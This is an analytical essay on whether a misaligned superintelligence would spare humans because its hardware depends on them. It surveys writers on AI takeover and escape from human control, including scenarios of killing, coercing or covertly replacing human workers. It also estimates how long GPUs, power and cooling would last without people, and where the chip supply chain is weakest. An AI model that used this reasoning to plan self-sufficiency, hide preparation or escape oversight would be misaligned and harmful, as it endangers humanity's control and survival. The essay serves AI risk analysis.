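# Would a misaligned AI keep humans alive because its hardware depends on them?

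## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Large AI models run on computers in data centres, and those computers depend on human work. Technicians replace failed parts, and other people run the power stations, chip factories, mines and ships that supply electricity and new parts. The dependence argument, which several writers have made, is that even a hostile AI would have an instrumental reason to keep humans alive, because its machines would eventually stop working without them.

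Some researchers expect that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, even if it did not hate people. The argument is a response to that worry. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### Why a misaligned AI might want people out of the way

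An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. For example, someone who wants to see the sea has an instrumental reason to buy a train ticket. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected any sufficiently advanced AI system to have several tendencies, including protecting itself and acquiring resources, unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

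Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, stated this idea as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones. The usual example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because the world would then contain fewer paperclips. The same reasoning applies to a system that proves theorems or trades shares.

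On this view, people are a threat because they can switch the system off. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first. He also points out that the living world holds a lot of energy, which an AI that didn't care about living things could use.

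People disagree about how strong these tendencies would be in a real system. Those who make the dependence argument mostly accept the tendencies, but argue that self-preservation would give the AI a reason not to kill everyone, because its hardware depends on humans.

### The argument in steps

Written out, it goes like this:

1. The AI has goals that it can reach only if it lasts, or if a successor with the same goals does.
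2. The hardware it runs on breaks down.
3. Repairing and replacing that hardware takes industry that people run.
4. The AI cannot yet replace that industry with machines of its own.
5. So killing everyone would end the AI's own prospects, and it has an instrumental reason not to.

The word "yet" in premise 4 matters because the AI's reason to keep people alive lasts only as long as that premise is true. The step to 5 also assumes that the AI's machines would fail before it could build its own replacement industry. If the machines could run unattended for ten years and the AI could build that industry in five, all four premises would be true on the day it killed everyone, and the conclusion would still be false. The argument also requires the AI to know that it depends on people, and the premises don't specify how many people it needs.

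### Neyer's essays

Mark Neyer, who worked on data-centre reliability at Google, published a long version of the argument in April 2022, titled *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*. It starts from a mathematical model in which agents gather resources and the powerful ones eventually take over the space that humans occupy. The agent in that model knows the whole state of the universe, exists apart from the resources it owns, and never loses anything to wear and tear. Neyer thinks each simplification is harmless alone, but he argues that together they remove every way the agent could harm itself by accident.

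Neyer then puts the missing parts back by treating the AI as a network of components, such as memory chips, cables and cooling pumps, each of which depends on others and might fail at any time. The AI has only a rough map of the world, on which it has to draw a line between itself and everything else. If it draws the line too wide, it leaves alone some resources it could have used, but if it draws the line too narrow, it may dismantle something it needs, such as a power station or the crew inside. Because the second mistake can be fatal, Neyer expects a careful AI to err on the wide side and support the people in its supply chain.

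Neyer thinks an AI that copied itself for protection would face a new danger, because two copies in two data centres might each conclude that the other had gone wrong. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that if he were an AI he might not fully trust copies of himself, but would trust them far more than the rest of the world. Donald Hobson, another commenter, found it contradictory that Neyer's AI relies on humans whose goals are nothing like its own, yet fears an exact copy of itself. Hobson's objection is hard to answer, but the point about where to draw the line does not depend on the claim about copies.

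Neyer returned to the subject later in 2022 with *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, an entry for the "AI Worldview" prize of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund had estimated that if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across intellectual work) by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI. Neyer argued that 5% was more realistic. Hardware breaks all the time, he wrote, and an AI could not replace the global supply chain behind its hardware without great expense and risk. He added that people might also be worth keeping as a hedge, since the disasters that would destroy an AI are not the ones that would destroy humans.

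Neyer offers no calculation that leads from these points to a threefold cut, so the 5% is a judgement. He is not optimistic about AI in general. He believes that nobody can solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He thinks the fund's 15% was probably too low if the AI has no reason of its own to keep people around.

Ngo had already raised the main difficulty in reply to the April essay. He thought Neyer had a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". Neyer quotes this in the prize essay and agrees that gradual automation may well happen, but he argues that it might not be bad. He would count it as a great outcome if an AI altered human biology over a hundred years until people were partly machines, provided they kept the main facets of humanity. One reader asked why the AI would replace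 people with better versions of themselves rather than with obedient robots that feel nothing. The dependence argument gives no reason to expect improved people rather than robots, and Neyer offers no other reason.

A blogger who writes as apxhard made a similar case in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025. In it, apxhard imagines an AI that tries to list everything that keeps it running. The list starts with the data centres, power supply and cooling water, then grows to include the factories that make fans and processors, those factories' suppliers, and even the people who guard a cobalt mine in the Congo. Because the AI can never finish the list, it can never test in advance a plan to replace the whole chain with robots at once, and apxhard concludes that its safest course is to keep people happy. This is a good reason to distrust a plan to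 replace everything at once, but a much weaker reason to expect the AI to leave the chain alone, because it could replace one piece at a time while people were still around to fix whatever went wrong.

### The AI Impacts post

Jeffrey Heninger made a narrower claim in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. The title states his thesis, with TAI standing for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. He disputes a line in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as lethal as "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead".

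Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict. He puts the lifespan of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large AI models) at about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which engineers have not written down but learn through practice and pass on by working side by side. Other organisations have found it hard to copy. If an AI killed all these people in a society like today's, it would be committing what Heninger calls murder-suicide.

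Heninger considers several objections. One is that a very capable AI could work out how to do everything itself. He grants that it might, but says it could not be confident of this without trying, so killing everyone would risk its whole future on untested skills. Another is that the AI could practise first. He replies that people would notice, because he thinks it is far easier to find out whether a superintelligent AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. The AI might instead enslave or win over the people who have the skills, but there are many of them, scattered across the world, and he expects this to be harder than persuading a small group of the AI's own choosing.

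The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that such an AI would have no long-term goals, and so would have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. He does not call that case safe, since some people kill others and then themselves.

Heninger's point about practice is the most open to doubt. People would certainly notice an AI running a chip factory, but they might be pleased. If companies hand their factories over to AI because it is cheaper, the AI gets its practice with their approval, and they see the activity that Heninger wants to treat as a warning sign as good business.

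Neyer and Heninger both defend something weaker than premise 4. They need only show that the AI cannot be sure it could run a chip industry. That is easier to believe, but it makes the conclusion depend on how much risk the AI would accept, and an AI that expected people to switch it off next month might accept a lot.

### What the pessimists accept

Some readers of Heninger's post thought he had missed the point. One commented on the LessWrong copy that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent of humanity, and would be unlikely to overlook such an obvious mistake. This is a fair reply, but the commenter concedes that the AI would have to become independent first.

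Yudkowsky also concedes that a superintelligence needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on. He therefore doesn't accept an engineered pandemic as a substitute in his own argument, since it would kill the workers without replacing them. He prefers the example of algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight. In his scenario, the AI turns algae into microscopic factories that can build enough computing hardware to run it, and only then does everyone suddenly die. The sudden deaths that Heninger objects to would thus follow a period of preparation that people may not have noticed. Heninger grants that an AI could prepare in some such way, but he thinks people would detect this much more easily than a lie about the AI's goals. He and Yudkowsky disagree much less about what would happen to an AI that skipped the preparation.

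Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power, robots and industry behind them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last person, she writes, or they would destroy themselves too. She forecasts that they will more likely than not get there within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, gives a median of fifty years.

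A sceptic about extinction reached the same requirement by another route. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a small team that tried to describe how an AI could kill every last human with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, reports that this would be very hard but not out of the question, and that the AI would need four things:

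- an objective to cause extinction
- control of the key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it

His reason for the last item is that survivors would be scattered, so to kill them all the AI would have to keep working after society began to collapse. Even an AI with no wish to outlive humanity would therefore need some independence from people, but only until it had killed everyone.

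### Three different conclusions

The word "doom" covers several outcomes. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, some people use it for literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The dependence argument bears on these very unequally, and readers can take it to support any of three claims:

- A misaligned AI would not kill everyone suddenly.
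- It would not kill everyone ever.
- It would leave people free and in charge.

Heninger argues only for the first, and only for an AI that has not yet shown it can sustain itself. Yudkowsky and Cotra agree with him that far. Their shared premises imply that a sudden attack could make sense for an AI only once it has its own industry.

The second claim holds only if premise 4 stays true forever or the AI has some other reason to keep people once machines can do their work. A commenter on the prize essay thought three things would have to be true: molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule, possibly including copies of themselves) is impossible, maintaining infrastructure with robots alone is impossible or highly impractical, and nobody can engineer a creature much better at maintenance than a human. The list is a little too strict, since Neyer could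 fall back on his claims that people take few resources to keep and are useful as a hedge, but those are separate arguments that can't rely on the AI's present dependence. apxhard goes furthest, expecting even an AI that cares only about paperclips to help humanity thrive.

The third claim concerns disempowerment, the lasting loss of human control over the world, whether or not people survive. None of the premises is about freedom. An AI that needs power-station crews needs them alive and working, but it could still coerce them heavily. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Ngo reminded Neyer that many rulers in history met their need for cheap labour by enslaving people, and Neyer agreed that this was "definitely" a risk. Neyer also said that a malevolent AI that still depended on people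 would probably try to set up a single world government so that it could control them from one point.

That is hard to reconcile with Neyer's 5%. The Future Fund's 15% covered any drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential through loss of control, so a world where an AI keeps its workers alive and permanently under orders counts fully towards it. To lower the 15% to 5%, Neyer needs the third claim as well as the first two.

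## How long does computing hardware last without people to tend it?

Neyer begins his case for the dependence argument by claiming that machines break all the time. Records from large GPU fleets partly support this, since something in a big data centre fails every few hours. But most of those failures end with a restart, and probably only a low single-digit percentage of chips die each year. If everyone vanished, an AI would run short of electricity long before it ran short of chips.

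### Why large jobs stop so often

The usual reference point is Meta's training of its Llama 3 language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training the largest model, which used up to 16,384 GPUs. Training stopped 466 times in that period. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

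Two of the published figures need correcting. The log lists 148 stops under "Faulty GPU" as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The individual counts add up to 419, so the error is probably in the percentage. In that case, GPU problems of all kinds caused about 64% of the unexpected stops, not the 58.7% that Meta states. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 stops, including the planned ones.

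A job this size stops often even though each chip rarely fails. The GPUs pool their results after every round of calculation, so when one fails the rest have to wait. If each device runs for an average time T between faults, a job using N devices runs for roughly T divided by N between faults. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory stopped the Llama 3 job 220 times, a rate of one fault per GPU every 11 years. Because the job used 16,384 GPUs, these faults stopped it an average of once every six hours, or just under.

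The rule is only approximate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later job at Meta, with about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, a 100,000-GPU job would stop every 50 minutes at that rate, but the paper reports a stop every 18 minutes. Part of the gap may be because a cluster of that size spans several buildings and has far more network components that can fail. The rule is also inaccurate across different fleets. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job, a threefold difference where the rule predicts a sixteenfold one.

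Better software greatly reduces the time lost to these stops. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta spent up to ten of every 18 minutes restarting everything, so the machines did useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues changed the system so that only the group containing the failed GPU drops out, which raised useful time to 80%.

An AI that only wanted to keep its existing copies running would have an easier task than training, because each copy needs a limited group of chips and a fault in one group doesn't affect the others. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports running a language model with 70 billion parameters on groups of 16 old GPUs. Larger models need larger groups, but still far fewer than 100,000 chips working in sync.

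### Which faults are permanent

Software can fix many faults without anyone touching the machine, by restarting a program, resetting a GPU or rebooting a server. Other faults need a new part. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists Meta's rate of training failures and its rate of hardware swaps as separate measures. On the AMD chips that Meta recently added to its fleet, the training-failure rate has more than halved from its peak as engineers resolved new kinds of failure.

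Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in 63 servers. Over 55 days, the operators recorded 17 failure events. Ten of these came with an error code from the GPU, and the prescribed response to each code is a restart, a reset or a reboot. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of jobs because it was faulty, slow or suspect. Similarly, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong numerical results to just seven servers. An AI that permanently switched off its few worst servers would therefore have far fewer interruptions.

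ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had more than 55,000 training incidents in three months, across 778,135 jobs. Wan and colleagues list only 188 of these as GPU memory errors, 76 as unavailable GPUs and 47 as disk faults. The true hardware share must be higher, because the largest group is nearly 20,000 errors in CUDA, the software that lets programs use NVIDIA's GPUs, and either broken chips or bad code can cause those errors. In one month of large jobs, engineers investigated 62 cases of a program trying to access memory it wasn't allowed to use, and attributed 41 to the user's code and 21 to the infrastructure.

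Cao and colleagues have the clearest data on permanent failures. They bought 128 second-hand NVIDIA V100 GPUs, put them in servers made of other used parts, and ran the cluster for a year. It had 58 incidents, and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight needed new parts: one GPU, five CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run each server) and two network cards. Losing one GPU in 128 over the year is an annual failure rate of 0.8%. This estimate is weak because a single failure would be unsurprising at any true rate from close to zero up to about 4%, and because the team had stress-tested the cards beforehand and discarded the weak ones. The team's headline figure is 6.25%, which they calculated by dividing all eight failed parts by the number of GPUs.

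*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites the most worrying figure, IBM's report that hardware in its AI clusters fails at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures need repair by the vendor. It isn't clear whether this is a percentage of chips or of whole servers. If it means chips, the hardware is much more fragile than data from the other fleets suggests.

Some faults that a reset would fix can last a long time if nobody is watching. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. One memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. An AI could do that monitoring itself, but it could not restock the spare rows of memory inside each GPU, which take over when other rows fail. Once the spares run out, further faults can disable the GPU, and Delta's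 staff replace cards that repeatedly report this problem.

### How many chips would be left

Suppose that all 220 GPU faults in the Llama 3 log had killed a chip. That would be an annual failure rate of about 9%. If the rate stays constant, the share of chips still working after t years is

e^(−0.09t)

which gives about 41% after ten years. A stock of 100,000 chips would fall to 1,000 after ln(100) ÷ 0.09, or about 51 years.

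The 9% figure is too high because it counts interruptions as permanent failures. The same two causes, faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory, accounted for 205 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later job. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 3% of GPUs a year, and many of those chips will have recovered too.

Older evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analysed its 18,688 GPUs, which had more than 100,000 years of combined use. *SSH-Net* (2026) reanalyses the data and counts 19,319 GPUs, including replacements. The first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the computer for 1,127 of them, and a memory error too large to correct automatically for 3,093. Together, these failures affected about 4% of GPUs a year. Many were real losses,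 as *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) describes both events as signs of failing resistors on the circuit board, which often led to replacement.

| Evidence | Annual rate | Working after 10 years | Years for 100,000 chips to fall to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, stoppages | 9% | 41% | 51 |
| *SSH-Net*, first failures on Titan | 4% | 67% | 115 |
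| Salpekar and colleagues, stoppages | 3% | 74% | 154 |
| Cao and colleagues, dead GPUs | 0.8% | 92% | about 580 |

An annual failure rate of 1–4% is a better working estimate than 9%. If IBM's lower figure of 2% a month refers to chips, only about 9% of them would survive ten years, and 100,000 chips would dwindle to 1,000 in less than 20 years.

The last column should not be taken literally, because the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, a chip that has run for fifty years is no more likely to fail in the next year than one that has run for two, but real components wear out. The calculation is reasonable for the years the studies cover and probably too optimistic beyond them.

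An AI could also slow its losses by running only some of its chips at a time. If it ran 1,000 and left the other 99,000 wired up but switched off, even a 9% annual failure rate would use up only 90 chips a year. At that rate the reserve would take 1,100 years to run out, longer than the building would last, so the limit would be how well idle electronics survive damp, corrosion and ageing capacitors.

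### Five to seven years, or decades?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that GPUs could last for decades, rather than the five to seven years given in Heninger's AI Impacts post, if the AI kept them free of dust and ran them well below their rated temperature.

Replacement schedules are a poor guide to how long GPUs last, because most GPUs still work when companies retire them. According to Cao and colleagues, data centres typically retire GPUs after about three years, in line with their warranties, to make room for faster ones. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch and sells second-hand for about $60, yet only one of the used cards in the Cambridge-led team's cluster failed in a year.

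Titan's record is also evidence of a longer hardware life than Heninger estimates, since about 78% of its GPUs never recorded either of the two main failures. But its operators had to carry out three rounds of repairs to keep it running, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. Without people to make those repairs, a design flaw like the bad resistors would have caused more and more of the GPUs to fail.

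The data support Byrnes on temperature. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that reliability depended on how well heat escaped. The *SSH-Net* analysis found that GPUs in the top section of each cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom. Newer chips may be less robust. Memory errors occur 3.2 times as often per GPU on NVIDIA's H100 as on the older A100, according to figures cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

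On this evidence, Heninger's figure is too short for most chips, at least as a physical limit. Byrnes's figure is plausible for chips an AI treats gently, but it is an extrapolation, because no large fleet of modern GPUs is decades old yet.

### The parts around the chip

A GPU is useful only while the server around it works. Cao and colleagues' cluster had 16 servers with room for two CPUs each, and five CPUs failed in a year, or about 16%. If each server needs both CPUs and that rate held, only 4% of the servers would still be running after ten years, although 92% of the GPUs would still work. Five failures among used processors are weak evidence, but even at a third of that rate, about two in three servers would have failed after ten years.

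New equipment fails less often. In the Llama 3 log, server parts other than GPUs, such as network cards, drives, power supplies and CPUs, caused 21 stops across roughly 2,000 servers. That is an annual rate of about 7% of servers, and some of the faults will have been temporary, as with the GPUs. The switches that connect the servers are even more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a report from the Chinese company Alibaba that 0.051% of them crash or have a critical error each month, or about 0.6% a year.

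A commenter on Neyer's prize essay thought an AI could plan around these weak points. Disks, fans and capacitors usually fail before silicon does, the commenter wrote, and they are also easier to make. To get through a decade without maintenance, the AI could leave many of its drives switched off as spares and keep more than three copies of its data. This would work for storage, because a spare drive can take over automatically. Fans are harder to replace this way because a spare has to be in the right place, and someone or something would have to move working parts from dead servers into live ones.

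Shared systems can also stop every server at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages in the period that Cui and colleagues studied, none of them caused by GPU errors. Three came from the network, two from the file system and two from maintenance, and one followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

### What would stop first if nobody came to work

All these failure rates come from buildings with staff, steady power and working cooling. If everyone died, the power would go first.

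Many power stations would soon run out of fuel. A gas-fired plant keeps almost no gas on site, and the pressure in its pipeline would last from hours to a few days once the wells and compressor stations stopped. A coal plant may have a month or more of coal in its yard, but workers have to move it to the boilers' bunkers, which hold roughly a day's supply. Hydroelectric dams, wind farms and solar farms need no fuel, and many already run with nobody on site.

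The grid could fail before the fuel ran out. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but human operators handle larger ones by starting plants, rerouting power or cutting off customers. The North American blackout of August 2003 shows how quickly a strained grid can fail when operators don't intervene. An alarm system in an Ohio control room failed soon after two in the afternoon, so the operators didn't notice that power lines were sagging into trees and shutting off. About two hours later, some 50 million people lost power.

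That was a hot day with heavy demand, and a quieter grid might hold for longer. But if everyone died, demand would fall quickly and unevenly, which is also dangerous for a grid. In April 2025 the grid in mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds after voltages rose too high. AI data centres would add to the problem, since Meta found that its GPUs could start or stop work together and instantly change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts.

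A reasonable guess is that most large grids would last between a few hours and a few days without people. Grid controllers already work through computers, so an AI with access to those systems could take over much of their work and might keep a region with plenty of hydroelectric power running for weeks. It still couldn't clear a fallen tree from a power line without a machine at the site.

Nuclear plants would not make up for the lost power. A reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, but it normally shuts down when it loses its connection to the grid. The fuel then keeps producing heat, at about 1.5% of the reactor's full output after an hour and 0.4% after a day, and most designs need electric pumps to carry this heat away. American plants keep about seven days of diesel for their emergency generators. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out most of the generators, and three reactors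 melted down within about four days.

When the grid fails, a data centre switches to batteries that last minutes, and then to diesel generators. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres for reliability, sets a minimum of 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for two or three days. An AI could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of its servers, but the gain is limited because a large generator burns a lot of fuel even when nearly idle.

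Cooling depends on the same electricity. If the pumps and fans stop while the servers keep running, a densely packed hall can overheat within minutes, and the chips slow down and then switch off to prevent damage. Even with working cooling, Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

Many sites also cool themselves by evaporating water, often a litre or more for each kilowatt-hour the servers use. Mains water depends on electric pumps, so the supply would fail soon after the grid, and a 12-hour tank would not help for long. Sites that circulate coolant in a sealed loop and release the heat to outside air can keep cooling without a water supply until their pumps, fans or filters fail.

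Solar panels and batteries on site, the kind of set-up Byrnes has in mind, would last far longer than any of this. Panels lose around half a per cent to one per cent of their output each year and can work for 30 years. But an AI would need a lot of them. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, while a 400-watt panel in a fairly sunny place averages about 80 watts over day and night. Each chip would therefore need about nine panels, plus roughly 10 kilowatt-hours of battery for the night. A thousand chips would need about 9,000 panels and 100,000 chips about 900,000, not counting the power for the rest of the servers and the cooling.

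Most existing solar panels would not help straight away. Their inverters, which turn a panel's output into mains current, usually shut off when the grid goes down, and someone would have to rewire them. An AI that had arranged for a large independent solar plant beforehand would avoid both problems. The plant's inverters and batteries would probably wear out before its panels or most of the AI's chips, typically after 10 to 15 years, so the AI would have about that long to find or make replacements.

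## How much human industry does it take to replace a chip?

A replacement GPU depends on companies in Asia, Europe and North America, and at several steps fewer than six companies supply most of the world. An AI that only wanted to maintain its existing hardware would need very few new chips a year, but making even one would take almost the whole supply chain. When parts of that chain have failed recently, chipmakers have coped because people drew on stockpiles and found other suppliers.

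### From quartz to server

The table shows some of the most concentrated steps. Most of its figures come from *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of the industry from a Taiwanese government office. The quartz entry is from *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, by the commodities research firm CRU. The wafer figure is from Quartr's *Siltronic (WAF) Investor presentation summary* (2026), which covers a German wafer maker.

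| Step | Leading suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Purest quartz | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | The only two that can make it economically at scale |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers | Top five companies cover 75% of demand |
| High-end photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | About three-quarters of the market |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Sole supplier |
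| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | 72.3% of revenue, early 2026 |
| Contract packaging and testing | ASE, Amkor, JCET | 72% of the top ten's revenue, 2024 |

Wafer makers use the quartz for crucibles, the bowls in which they melt very pure silicon. They slowly pull one large crystal out of the melt and slice it into thin discs called wafers. The German company Wacker is the largest supplier of this silicon to the chip industry, according to its own analysis in its *Annual Report 2025*. Crucibles wear out after 300 to 400 hours, according to the investment firm Konvoy, so a wafer plant needs a steady supply.

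The crucible has to be extremely pure, or it contaminates the silicon. The best quartz for crucibles comes from Spruce Pine in North Carolina. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary (Goodin, 2026), lists it as more than 99.999% pure. China announced large new deposits in April 2025, but initial tests showed a purity of 99.995% to 99.998%, which means at least two to five times as much impurity. Factories can also grow quartz, but it costs about $200 a kilogram, compared with $12 or less for mined quartz. Companies therefore rarely substitute it, though an AI that cared more about survival than profit could accept the cost.

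Fabs need many gases and chemicals. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on wafers, typically keeps for a year or less, so a decade's supply would spoil. Helium cools the wafers and carries reactive chemicals into the machines. It also reveals leaks in vacuum chambers because its atoms slip through tiny holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

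A fab prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Inside ASML's machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors made by the German company Zeiss direct the light onto the wafer. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, and suppliers provide about 80% of the company's bill of materials. Those figures cover all of ASML's products. The number of parts in one EUV machine depends on what counts as a part. The usual figure is 100,000, but Trumpf, which makes the laser, has counted 457,329 in the laser alone.

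EUV machines need constant upkeep. ASML stations engineers near its customers' fabs, and tin gradually dirties the mirror closest to the plasma until someone has to replace it. Still, about 95% of the lithography systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are in use, although most are simpler than EUV machines. An AI that controlled working fabs might therefore go many years without new lithography machines, as long as it had spare parts and someone to install them.

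An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Most of the other machines it passes through come from a few American and Japanese companies, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had more than 90% of its capacity in Taiwan in late 2025. Chipmaking as a whole is less concentrated. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finds that the ten largest manufacturers have about half of the world's capacity, although five economies have nearly 90% of it. An AI that could make do with older kinds of chip would have more factories to choose from.

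The processor also needs fast memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. TSMC usually mounts these stacks next to the processor on a shared piece of silicon. The package then goes on a small circuit board, and one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes almost all the insulating film for such boards. Foxconn and other contract manufacturers attach the finished parts to larger boards and build the servers.

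Finished chips are light and valuable enough to send by air, but some of the equipment and materials needed to make them are much harder to move. An EUV machine fills about 40 freight containers, and liquid helium travels in insulated tanks. An AI that controlled only one country would still need this transport because, as interface's *Global semiconductor value chain* points out, no region has the entire production chain on its own territory.

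American companies hold 68% of the market for chip-design software and reusable designs, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), but an AI replacing its existing chips could skip the design step by using the old design files.

The consultancy Deloitte estimated that more than two million people worked directly in the chip industry in 2021. The chipmaker TSMC had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024, and Siltronic, one of the five big wafer makers, has 4,300 at four sites. These counts leave out most of the miners, power-station crews and ship crews the industry relies on.

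### How few chips an AI would need

The industry is this large because it supplies the whole world. An AI that only replaced its losses would need a tiny share of the output. If it had 100,000 GPUs and lost 1–4% of them each year, it would need 1,000 to 4,000 replacements. About 60 chips the size of NVIDIA's H100 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so even if half of them were faulty, 4,000 good chips would take only about 130 wafers.

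ASML's main EUV machine can process 230 wafers an hour, so it could print one layer on all 130 wafers in a little over half an hour. The memory would take more wafers, but the total would still be a tiny share of the industry's output. Wafer makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI (2026), or about 118 million wafers 300 mm across.

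The AI couldn't shrink the supply chain in proportion to the number of chips it needed. To make 130 wafers instead of millions, it would still need crucibles, photoresist, helium, an EUV machine, and people or machines able to repair all the equipment. Today's fabs need all of these, though a simpler supply chain designed for robots might need fewer.

Small volumes make it easier to stockpile whatever keeps well. A modest store of quartz or blank wafers could last such an AI for decades, and so could a store of finished chips. But the AI would have to keep making materials that spoil or leak away and custom parts that wear out, or find a way to do without them.

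### Two recent shortages

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the area around Spruce Pine, and both quartz producers stopped work. Some people had expected such a stoppage to be catastrophic. Hunterbrook quotes an expert from Ed Conway's book *Material World*, who said that contaminating the two mines with the right powder could end world production of chips and solar panels within six months.

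Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* reports that TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Infineon expected no significant disruption because they had enough stock. According to the website techyes (2024), Sibelco's plant had only minor damage, and by 10 October the company was gradually returning to full capacity.

This shows that the industry had enough stock to get through a stoppage of about two weeks. It doesn't refute Conway's expert, who was talking about lasting contamination. Both producers went on with plans to expand in 2025, so the chip industry may come to rely on Spruce Pine even more.

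The helium shortage of 2026 was a harder test. At the start of March, Iranian drone strikes shut down Ras Laffan, a Qatari gas complex that produced about 30% of the world's helium. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Taiwan was even more exposed. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, which include helium, came from Qatar that year, up from 46% four years earlier. Taiwan had become more dependent on one supplier even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused a shortage of helium and neon in the meantime, which was a clear warning.

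Helium is harder to stockpile than quartz because liquid helium slowly boils away even in an insulated tank, and a shipping container keeps it for only about six weeks. The war also trapped about 200 of these containers in the Strait of Hormuz, and repositioning them could take months, according to *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026). Further strikes in March damaged production lines that could take years to rebuild.

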